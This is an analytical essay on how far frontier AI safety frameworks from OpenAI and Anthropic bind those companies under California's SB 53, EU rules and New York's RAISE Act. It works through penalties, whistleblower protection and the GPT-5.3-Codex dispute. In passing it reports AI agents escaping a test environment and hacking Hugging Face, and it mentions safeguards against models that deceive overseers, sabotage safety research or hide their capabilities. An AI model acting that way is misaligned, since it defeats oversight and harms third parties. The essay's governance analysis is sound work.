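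In the FGF, self-improvement is part of loss of control. OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", which implies that the self-improvement part is more settled. Yet the tiers combine how well a model performs long tasks with how well it deceives its overseers, and do not measure research speed. A model that doubled the productivity of OpenAI's researchers but had no ability to evade monitoring could reach the PF's High level without, on a plain reading, fully matching Tier 2 of the FGF.

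Anthropic's RSP has two alternative tests for automated research. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is met if the rate of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation, such that the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest sustained rate on record without them, measured over at least three generations of models.

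Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds because progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute as the year before and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

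Anthropic narrowed the second test in version 3.4. If AI tools made research much faster but other causes slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant, the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The PF's High level depends on how much a model helps researchers, so a model could reach it well before overall progress accelerated.

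### What only the RSP contains

Neither of OpenAI's documents has an equivalent of the RSP's Risk Reports, Frontier Safety Roadmap or industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic's summary of the FCF doesn't mention any of them either.

Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers Anthropic's models together and must reach a conclusion. For each threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's practices have departed from those described in the previous report, it must discuss noteworthy cases and how they affect the level of risk.

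Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, but it must still acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including threats from employees and the models themselves. Another is to make Anthropic's internal testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments", but it must report whether it met them.

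The industry-wide recommendations set out what Anthropic thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. They are much more demanding than its own plans. At the automated-research threshold, a developer should be able to argue that even insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer would also probably need RAND Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protecting model weights from theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, and version 3.0 of the RSP dropped its earlier pause commitment for similar reasons.

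The RSP is broader than a compliance framework because it also includes a reporting duty, a set of goals and advice to the industry. Only the reporting duty is a firm promise. Williams and Freund value the added transparency but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

### Outside review and reports

Under the RSP, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information an outside safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. It must also obtain a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though that review need not be public. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether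 its judgments were right.

OpenAI promises less, stating in the FGF only that it "may" seek input from independent experts, including third-party evaluators, when it assesses risks or safeguards. That can satisfy SB 53, which sets no minimum for outside assessment. Zhu found that version 2 of the PF also leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, although in the first version the company committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access.

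The FGF is more specific about reports on individual models. OpenAI documents its risk assessment for every covered model in a Safety and Security Model Report and publishes details when the model launches. The FGF also uses this term for California's transparency report. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code.

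### A model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon

All four documents address the danger that a model could give a person with basic scientific training enough help to make a known biological weapon. However, Anthropic's summary of the FCF does not explain how that framework would apply if tests showed that a new model could do this.

**Responsible Scaling Policy.** The model would reach the first threshold if it could significantly help such a person make or obtain, and also deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections from earlier versions of the policy, which include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users exempt from the screening, continual attempts to find ways around the safeguards, and controls against theft of the model. Anthropic expects these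 protections to keep users from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not guarantee this. Before one earlier launch, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary.

The **Frontier Compliance Framework** (FCF) has capability tiers for biological threats and describes mitigations for them. Anthropic's summary does not give the tier this model would reach, the test for reaching it or the safeguards that would follow. The ASL-3 protections may well apply under the FCF too, since Anthropic describes much of the framework as an evolution of its existing practices, but the summary does not confirm this.

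OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework places a model at Tier 2 if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Under its general rule, OpenAI would then withhold the model until safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

**Preparedness Framework.** The test for the High level is essentially the same as for Tier 2, but the response is more definite because OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases the model. Zhu describes one exception, which allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. The FGF has no such clause, so if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under the PF, it would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the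 FGF. Whether anyone could enforce that standard is a separate legal question.

OpenAI's threshold is easier to reach than the RSP's in one respect, because it requires only that the novice can create the threat, not deploy it. OpenAI also measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots were widespread. This fixed baseline prevents a model from falling below the threshold just because competing models are dangerous too. If OpenAI compared each new model with the current alternatives, the added help might look small every time, even as novices became more capable.

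## What makes a commitment in a compliance framework legally binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which makes the commitments in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) legally binding in California. The law sets no safety standard of its own, so what a developer must do depends on how it words its framework. In the FGF, for example, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, so it would break state law by deploying one. It could legally release a model without consulting outside experts, because the FGF says only that it "may" consult them.

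### Publishing, describing and complying

Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how the company approaches ten required subjects (codified text on Public.Law).

A company can fail at each of these duties separately. A company that sends its framework to the state but never puts it on its website has failed to publish it. One that publishes a framework without covering the security of unreleased model weights has failed to describe a required subject. One that promises to encrypt its weights and then leaves an unencrypted copy on a server has failed to comply with its framework, even if the framework is complete and easy to find.

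The company may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The company presumably must comply with the redacted passages too, since they remain part of its framework.

The duty to describe is light. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests a company could address third-party assessment by stating that it doesn't use third parties. A court might consult the committee's analysis but would not have to follow it.

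Only the duty to comply turns a company's own promise into a legal obligation, and summaries of the law often leave it out. Latham & Watkins writes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) that large developers must "design, implement, and publicly publish" a framework. AGORA's short summary of the Act also mentions only implementing and publishing. The duty to implement overlaps with the duty to comply, but only the duty to comply clearly covers a company that sets up a testing procedure, trains its staff to use it, and then skips it for one rushed launch.

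### The penalty clause

Under section 22757.15, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to a developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, fails to report a critical safety incident, or makes a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Midas Project, for example, could accuse OpenAI of a violation over GPT-5.3-Codex but could not sue for the penalty itself.

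The clause applies only to large developers, so it sets no civil penalty for a start-up that fails to publish a transparency report or report an incident. Latham & Watkins describes the penalties as applying to frontier developers' obligations in general, which is broader than the text of the statute.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a company could face a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and that the state concentrate on material failures. The final Act includes neither. Its good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework could still be liable for breaching it.

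The objection is weaker than it sounds because $1 million is the maximum penalty, and the amount must reflect the severity of the violation. The penalty for a missing signature should therefore be far smaller than for a missing safety test. Even the maximum is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold.

How to count violations is less clear. If a company promised to run a particular test before every deployment and skipped it for three models, that would naturally count as three violations. But if it promised continuous monitoring and switched the monitoring off for 90 days, a court could count one violation or 90, making the maximum penalty $1 million or $90 million. Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) note more generally in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation of a provider's own framework "remains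 legally unclear".

A federal contract can also override a commitment. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If such a contract required a developer to do something its framework ruled out, the developer could follow the contract without violating SB 53.

### Descriptions and commitments

To compare successive versions of safety frameworks, Zhu ranks commitments by the strength of their wording. "Must", "will" and "commit to" are the strongest, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". In Zhu's example, a developer replaced a promise that its safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" with a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". (A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough, and red-teaming means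 attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) If the developer had a duty to comply with its framework, leaving the safety case unchanged could breach the original wording but would hardly ever breach the new wording.

Zhu ranks present-tense descriptions of practice, such as "we test our models", with the strongest commitments. OpenAI wrote most of the FGF in the present tense. But Zhu's ranking is a research method and has no legal authority, so OpenAI could argue that these sentences only describe what it was doing in May 2026. OpenAI writes in the introduction that the FGF documents its "current technical and organizational processes".

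The argument that descriptions create no obligations is not very persuasive under SB 53. The Act requires a developer to describe its approach in a framework and then to comply with that framework. If the descriptions weren't binding, there would be little to comply with. The Act's rules on transparency reports also refer to "the requirements of the frontier AI framework", and the Act directs courts to construe it liberally in line with its purposes. A present-tense description therefore probably binds the company for as long as it remains in the framework.

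### Five sentences from the FGF

The following commitments, all from OpenAI's FGF, run roughly from the firmest to the most permissive.

OpenAI writes that it encrypts unreleased model weights in storage and during transfer, monitors them continuously and restricts access to them. An unencrypted copy of the weights on an employee's laptop would breach this commitment, and the Attorney General could prove it without arguing about how dangerous the model was. The access commitment is slightly less definite because OpenAI introduces multi-factor authentication and approval by several people with "e.g.", which suggests that they are examples. A system that lacked one of them but had other strong controls would probably not breach the commitment.

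Before deployment, covered models "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations". OpenAI compares the results with performance levels set in advance to judge whether a model may have reached a new risk tier. Releasing a covered model without these evaluations would be a breach, and so would choosing the performance levels after seeing the results. A short or easy set of tests would be harder to challenge, since OpenAI doesn't specify how many tests it will run or how difficult they will be. But it describes its evaluations elsewhere as "state-of-the-art", so the Attorney General could argue that badly outdated tests fall short. Expert witnesses would then have to debate what the state of the art was.

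OpenAI writes that a model "is not deployed" if its remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so the clearest breach would be to release a model unchanged after concluding that its risk was unacceptable. If some of its safety staff thought the risk was too high but the company's decision-makers disagreed, releasing the model would probably not breach the commitment. The commitment also doesn't expressly prevent OpenAI from internally using a model whose risk it considers unacceptable, because deployment under SB 53 means making a model available to a third party.

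But OpenAI can't call any risk acceptable. It also writes that it considers the scale and probability of harm, reviews the risk tiers, includes safety margins and documents why it considers the risk acceptable. If it did none of this before releasing a model that could design new biological weapons, it would breach these procedural commitments even if it insisted that the risk was acceptable. A missing document is also much easier to prove than a bad judgment. The Future of Life Institute criticizes company frameworks for having "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Both gaps make such commitments harder to enforce, because the Attorney General has no number to compare with the result and may not know whose decision counts.

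OpenAI estimates risks with its tiers "where appropriate and practicable". To establish a breach, the Attorney General would have to show that using the tiers was both appropriate and practicable, and that OpenAI had not used them. A breach would be easier to show for cyber offence, because OpenAI separately writes that it uses its tiers for that risk to make decisions. OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation.

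Finally, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". It cannot breach this sentence by consulting no one, although the sentence does help it meet the separate duty to describe how it approaches third-party assessment. In a more firmly worded passage, OpenAI writes that it takes additional evidence into account when it analyses whether a model has reached a threshold. But third-party evaluations are only one of the examples it lists after "such as", along with red-teaming and expert consultations, so it could probably rely on other evidence.

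The most enforceable of these commitments concern security and procedure, while those about how much risk is acceptable leave the decision largely to OpenAI.

### Commitments in Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic's announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) does not quote the framework's commitments, so it doesn't show how much of the FCF is firm.

Zhu reports one commitment, Anthropic's promise in section 7.1 of the FCF to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. SB 53 requires the new text and a justification, but not a changelog. If Anthropic published a revised FCF with a justification but no changelog, it would satisfy SB 53's rule on modifications but still violate SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework. A developer can therefore create additional legal duties for itself by adding commitments to its framework.

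The same reasoning applies to the security-audit commitments that Anthropic moved from its voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), to the FCF. If Anthropic kept the wording equally firm, the move gave the commitments more legal force, because SB 53 requires compliance with the FCF. Missing a goal in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic publishes under the RSP, would not violate Anthropic's duty to comply with the FCF.

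### Commitments written for European law

The FGF serves both California and the EU, and some of its commitments have little to do with California's definition of catastrophic risk. Those on harmful manipulation are the clearest example. OpenAI also promises to update reports on models covered by the EU AI Act, and to write a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU Code of Practice. SB 53 does not make clear whether California could penalize OpenAI for breaking these promises.

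The case for a penalty is that OpenAI designated the whole document as its framework under SB 53, without excluding the European passages, and the Act calls for liberal construction. The case against is that SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A promise about election interference would not normally be part of such protocols, even if it appears in the same document.

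The narrower reading seems better, at least for passages that OpenAI expressly limits to European law. It follows the statutory definition, and the broader reading would discourage companies from combining their legal documents. But many passages serve both purposes. OpenAI applies the same deployment rule to catastrophic and systemic risks, so California could enforce it for a biological threat even if it could not for an influence operation.

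### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 also treats the two kinds of document differently when an employee reports a breach. Its Labor Code provisions protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract or company policy to stop them from giving certain information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also may not retaliate against them for doing so.

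The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals one of two things:

- the developer has violated the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act;
- its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of a catastrophic risk.

Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI learns that the company released a covered model without the evaluations promised in the FGF. Breaching the FGF violates the Act, so SB 53 protects her if she reports it, even if she thinks the model is harmless. If the company instead skipped a step that appears only in its voluntary Preparedness Framework (PF), SB 53 protects her report only when she reasonably believes that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger, or that the company also violated the Act, for example by falsely claiming to have taken the step.

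Before SB 53 passed, the working group that Governor Newsom convened wrote that releasing a model without following the company's safety policy might break no existing law, and suggested that policymakers consider broader whistleblower protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this passage. SB 53 solves the problem for a policy that a company designates as its legal framework. But if the company keeps a separate voluntary policy, an employee who reports a less serious breach of that policy may have no protection under the Act.

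The business groups preferred California's existing whistleblower law, which they said was clearer because it tied protection to illegal conduct. They argued that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger", and they were right that this phrase is harder to apply. An employee reporting a breach of the FGF can compare what the company did with what it wrote, but to report a breach of the PF alone, she may have to judge how dangerous the model is. Removing the danger ground would still have left her with less protection, since a serious danger need not involve breaking the law.

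Employees without safety responsibilities can still use an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 53 expressly preserves this right. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore report a breach of the FGF, but could not use the Act's protection for reporting dangers. Contractors cannot use that protection either, because lawmakers removed them from the bill. This gap is significant because outside testers may be among the first to see a problem.

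The danger ground for reporting covers more models than the FGF. SB 53's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, including one below the compute threshold for a frontier model. An employee could therefore report a specific and substantial danger from a smaller model even if California's framework requirement did not apply to it.

A large developer must also give covered employees an internal channel for reporting either kind of concern anonymously. Employees must believe in good faith what they report, and the developer must send them monthly updates on its investigation.

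Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty for breaching a framework, but employees can sue over retaliation. If an employee shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief, and it can award attorney's fees if she wins. She can't use the lawsuit to make the developer follow its framework.

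### Legal force under the EU Code

In the EU, the FGF is a public summary, and OpenAI's fuller Safety and Security Framework is the main compliance document. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories to the EU Code must give the EU AI Office frameworks that meet specified risk-management criteria. Unlike in California, departing from the FGF is therefore not in itself a violation, though it could be evidence that OpenAI was also departing from the full framework.

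A signatory to the Code that ignored its own framework would weaken its claim to comply with the EU AI Act. But the Code is voluntary, so the Commission could fine the signatory only after finding that it had infringed the Act itself. The possible fine is much larger than California's. Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted, allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million.

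The AI Office can also question what a framework contains, because the EU Code sets criteria for it. A framework can comply with California's law without tiers for harmful manipulation, but the Code covers that risk and calls for measurable tiers. OpenAI would need to include tiers in its full framework or persuade the AI Office that it has another suitable way to decide when the risk is acceptable.

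OpenAI promises a remediation plan for failures to follow the Code, but the FGF includes no such plan for California. Correcting a breach in California might reduce the penalty, but SB 53 gives OpenAI no right to avoid a penalty by correcting the breach.

### Legal force under the RAISE Act

The FGF has no legal force under New York's RAISE Act before the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI does not name New York in the May 2026 text, but it describes the FGF as designed for "various frontier AI laws, including" those of California and the EU. That wording would allow OpenAI to use the same document in New York.

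If OpenAI does so, the FGF will probably bind it in much the same way as in California, because New York's amendments brought the Act close to SB 53. In both states, this depends on whether the law requires a developer to follow its own framework and penalizes it for not doing so. If the law required only publication, OpenAI could publish the FGF and then depart from it, as long as it made no false statements about doing so.

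When Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. Older comparisons overstate these penalties; the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for example, gave maximums of $10 million and $30 million because it was describing the bill that New York's legislature had passed earlier that year.

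New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services also has rulemaking power. If that power extends to the contents of frameworks, the office could require firmer commitments than California does. For example, if its rules made outside assessment compulsory, OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit" such assessment would no longer be enough.

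## Whether a voluntary policy can still create legal liability

A developer that breaks a promise in its voluntary policy may face liability under SB 53 even if it has named a different document as its legal framework. California's Attorney General could argue that the voluntary policy is itself a frontier AI framework, that the legal framework incorporates it, or that the developer misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The last argument is the strongest because it does not depend on which document the developer designated. No court is known to have ruled on any of them.

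### The statutory definition of a framework

SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, without mentioning the document's title or the developer's purpose in writing it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so it seems to fit. If it does, OpenAI would fail to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" by violating it, which the penalty clause punishes.

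The rest of the Act gives this argument some support. In its findings, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature used the term "frontier AI frameworks" for the policies that developers had already published voluntarily. The Act also has no procedure for registering a document as the framework, so OpenAI's statement that the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) is its framework has no express legal effect. And a court that must construe the Act liberally might be reluctant to let a developer make its firm promises in one document and designate another as its framework.

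If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were a framework in its own right, it would have to meet the Act's other requirements for frameworks, such as covering all ten required subjects. Anthropic could then be in violation for leaving a subject out of the RSP, even if the company's Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) covered that subject fully. The legislature is unlikely to have wanted this.

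The Attorney General could reply that the two documents form a single framework in two parts. But then it is hard to say which other documents belong to the framework. OpenAI's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan also contains documented protocols for dealing with dangerous incidents, so it might be part of the framework too, in which case OpenAI would have to publish it. A court could include only documents that the developer has already published, but the definition contains no such limit.

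OpenAI could also rely on the phrase "its frontier AI framework", which appears in the developer's duties to review, update and comply. The singular "framework" suggests one identifiable document, and OpenAI has identified the FGF. The word "its" is weaker evidence, because it only establishes whose framework the Act means, and the PF is also OpenAI's. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's guide, likewise assumed that large developers would compile their policies into one "unified" framework, although the firm was not considering a company that deliberately kept a second policy.

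Liability would also create a practical problem, because a company that could be fined for breaking a policy it had openly described as voluntary would have a reason to weaken or withdraw that policy. The Act encourages but does not require developers to go beyond industry best practice in their transparency report disclosures, so the legislature was evidently content to leave some good practice optional.

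If a developer designates a document that covers all ten subjects, that designation should probably prevail over the functional definition. The definition matters more when a developer has designated nothing. Google DeepMind, for example, appears to have only its Frontier Safety Framework, and the text does not identify it as the framework under SB 53. If there is no other document, either that policy is Google's legal framework or Google doesn't have one. Google would presumably prefer that the policy count, and the definition allows it.

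### References from one document to another

Even if the PF is not a frontier AI framework, parts of it could become binding if the FGF incorporates them by reference, meaning that it adopts their terms without repeating them. In the FGF, OpenAI states that the PF and FGF "together describe OpenAI's practices" and that more detail on deployment governance "can be found in" Appendix B of the PF, which could support this argument.

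The statement that the documents together describe OpenAI's practices is weak support for incorporating the whole PF, because it would be true even if the two documents were independent. OpenAI also says it uses the PF for practices that go beyond the law, which suggests it wants to keep the documents separate.

The reference to Appendix B is more specific and concerns internal governance, which SB 53 requires a framework to cover. The FGF refers to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on whether models are safe to deploy, but doesn't explain who belongs to it or how it reaches a recommendation. If OpenAI needs Appendix B to complete its description of governance, it can hardly deny that it has to follow the appendix. If the FGF's description is sufficient without the appendix, OpenAI can treat the reference as a suggestion for further reading.

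California courts generally require a contract to refer clearly and unequivocally to another document before they treat that document as part of the contract. The phrase "can be found in" probably doesn't meet that standard. A sentence such as "OpenAI governs deployment in accordance with Appendix B" would be much clearer. But a compliance framework isn't a contract, and no court has decided what test applies to one.

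Suppose Appendix B required the Safety Advisory Group to review every model at the High level, and OpenAI released one without asking the group. If the FGF incorporates the appendix, OpenAI has broken its legal framework. If it doesn't, the Attorney General can rely only on the FGF's own wording, under which the group's recommendations inform the decision "as available and appropriate". OpenAI could then argue that no recommendation was available.

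The PF could still be useful as evidence in such a case. The FGF gives no figure for the "acceptable" level of remaining risk, so if OpenAI released a model without a safeguard the PF called for, the Attorney General could cite the PF to show what OpenAI normally considered acceptable. A court could accept that evidence without making the PF binding. OpenAI would answer that the PF is deliberately stricter than the law, and the court would have to decide whether the safeguard was an extra precaution or part of the ordinary minimum.

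The argument is harder to make against Anthropic, which has separated its two documents more clearly. The argument's strength would depend largely on whether the FCF refers to the RSP for any of its procedures.

### False or misleading statements

SB 53 contains two bans on materially false or misleading statements. The first applies to every frontier developer and covers statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. The second applies only to large developers and covers statements about how they implement or comply with their frontier AI framework. Because the first ban is not limited to statements about the framework, it covers a voluntary policy and can also cover system cards, blog posts and interviews.

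The argument for liability is that a voluntary policy is a public statement of how a company manages catastrophic risk, so it is misleading if the company's practice differs from it in an important way. The company can then face the same penalty as for breaching its legal framework, even though it didn't have to write the policy.

A broken promise is not necessarily a false statement, which limits liability. Suppose a company promises in January to test every model for cyber risk, then skips the test in June because a competitor is about to release a similar model. If it intended in January to keep the promise, the promise was not a lie. The better argument for liability is that the policy was still on the company's website in June, where readers would take it as a description of current practice. The company could avoid that problem by announcing that it had skipped the test. SB 53 would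 then give the public accurate information about the departure from the voluntary policy but would not prevent it.

A statement must also be materially false or misleading, and the Act doesn't define "materially". Giving the wrong date for a test probably wouldn't be material, but claiming that an inactive safeguard was active probably would be.

The exception for good faith has two parts. The company must have made the statement in good faith, and the statement must have been reasonable under the circumstances. Three versions of the same false claim, that a company tested all its models for help with biological weapons, show the difference:

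- A manager knows that one model went untested. The exception does not apply, because the statement was not in good faith.
- A manager sincerely believes that the tests took place but never asks the testing team, which has been warning for weeks that it is behind schedule. The statement was in good faith but probably not reasonable, so the exception again does not apply.
- A manager checks the records, which show a completed test because of a software error that nobody could easily have noticed. The exception probably applies.

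The Act does not specify who has to prove good faith and reasonableness. The burden of proof could decide a close case, since the company would hold most of the evidence.

Another danger is that the RSP defines "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than the statute does. If Anthropic wrote in a blog post that its models posed very little catastrophic risk, the claim could be true under the RSP's definition and still mislead a reader who knew the statutory one. The RSP's footnote is a good defense when the claim appears in a Risk Report, but a weaker one when the claim circulates without the footnote.

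### Consumer-protection law

SB 53 expressly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. The most important of these in California is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A claim under this law that a company deceived the public about its safety practices does not have to concern catastrophic risk, so the law can apply to promises that SB 53 does not cover.

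On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over incidents that included an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The passage does not name the policies. If the state proves the allegation, a policy that OpenAI wrote voluntarily could help establish that the company deceived people.

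The suit makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Neither is a direct claim for SB 53's penalty, but a violation of SB 53 could count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53. The state also seeks injunctions and the surrender of profits, which SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for.

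OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the allegations at the time of IBTimes UK's report.

Public Citizen and three other private organizations have brought a similar case under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property, and they cannot collect civil penalties. It is also undecided whether they could use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce SB 53. The Act preserves existing remedies, which favours the plaintiffs,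 but it lets only the Attorney General seek its own penalty. The companies would argue that the legislature therefore wanted the Attorney General, not private plaintiffs, to enforce it.

Other states have comparable laws. Alabama's Attorney General is investigating whether OpenAI's safety controls violated the state's consumer-protection laws, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026).

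### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, is the best available test of these arguments. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company guarded against misuse by training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and by using automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

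According to Nolan, the PF requires safeguards to prevent models with high cyber risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the PF required them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It called the PF's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card released with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

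The parties therefore disagreed about both what the PF required and what the model could do. Several outside readers rejected OpenAI's account of the wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that after reading the documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side of the dispute, reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. Their agreement makes OpenAI's reading less plausible, but none of them had authority to settle what the PF required. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before releasing the model.

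The evidence about autonomy was less one-sided. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason for suspicion, but a model can outperform all others on these benchmarks and still not be autonomous enough to need the safeguards. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

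OpenAI handled the two uncertainties differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, but for autonomy it relied on the proxy tests and did not apply the extra safeguards. The difference may be defensible if the proxy tests were good, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to present its approach as consistently cautious.

The PF was likely OpenAI's legal framework in February, though this is unconfirmed. If it was, the Attorney General could have sued for a breach of it. The outcome would have depended largely on the disputed wording, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. In contract law, courts may resolve a remaining ambiguity against the party that wrote the text, which would hurt OpenAI. But a court might hesitate to penalize the company if its reading was reasonable. OpenAI's good faith would not be a defence under the Act, because the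 good-faith exception covers only statements.

A claim about misleading statements would have started with the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". If those included the misalignment safeguards, the sentence was misleading on its own. According to Gallagher, however, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the PF's standard. The Attorney General would have had to argue that this disclosure came too late in the document to correct the first impression. OpenAI could also have invoked the exception, because it had published its interpretation and had some test results to support it. Its argument about ambiguity is a better defence here than against a claim for breach.

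The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no enforcement action over the release has become public. The November suit arose from the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, so it may never produce a ruling on what the PF required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The same release under the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published the FGF less than four months after the dispute, but the timing alone does not show that the dispute caused it. OpenAI had a separate reason to write the FGF, which also serves as its public summary for the EU Code of Practice. Naming a framework in May also would not erase any violation in February, because it does not change which framework OpenAI had when it released the model.

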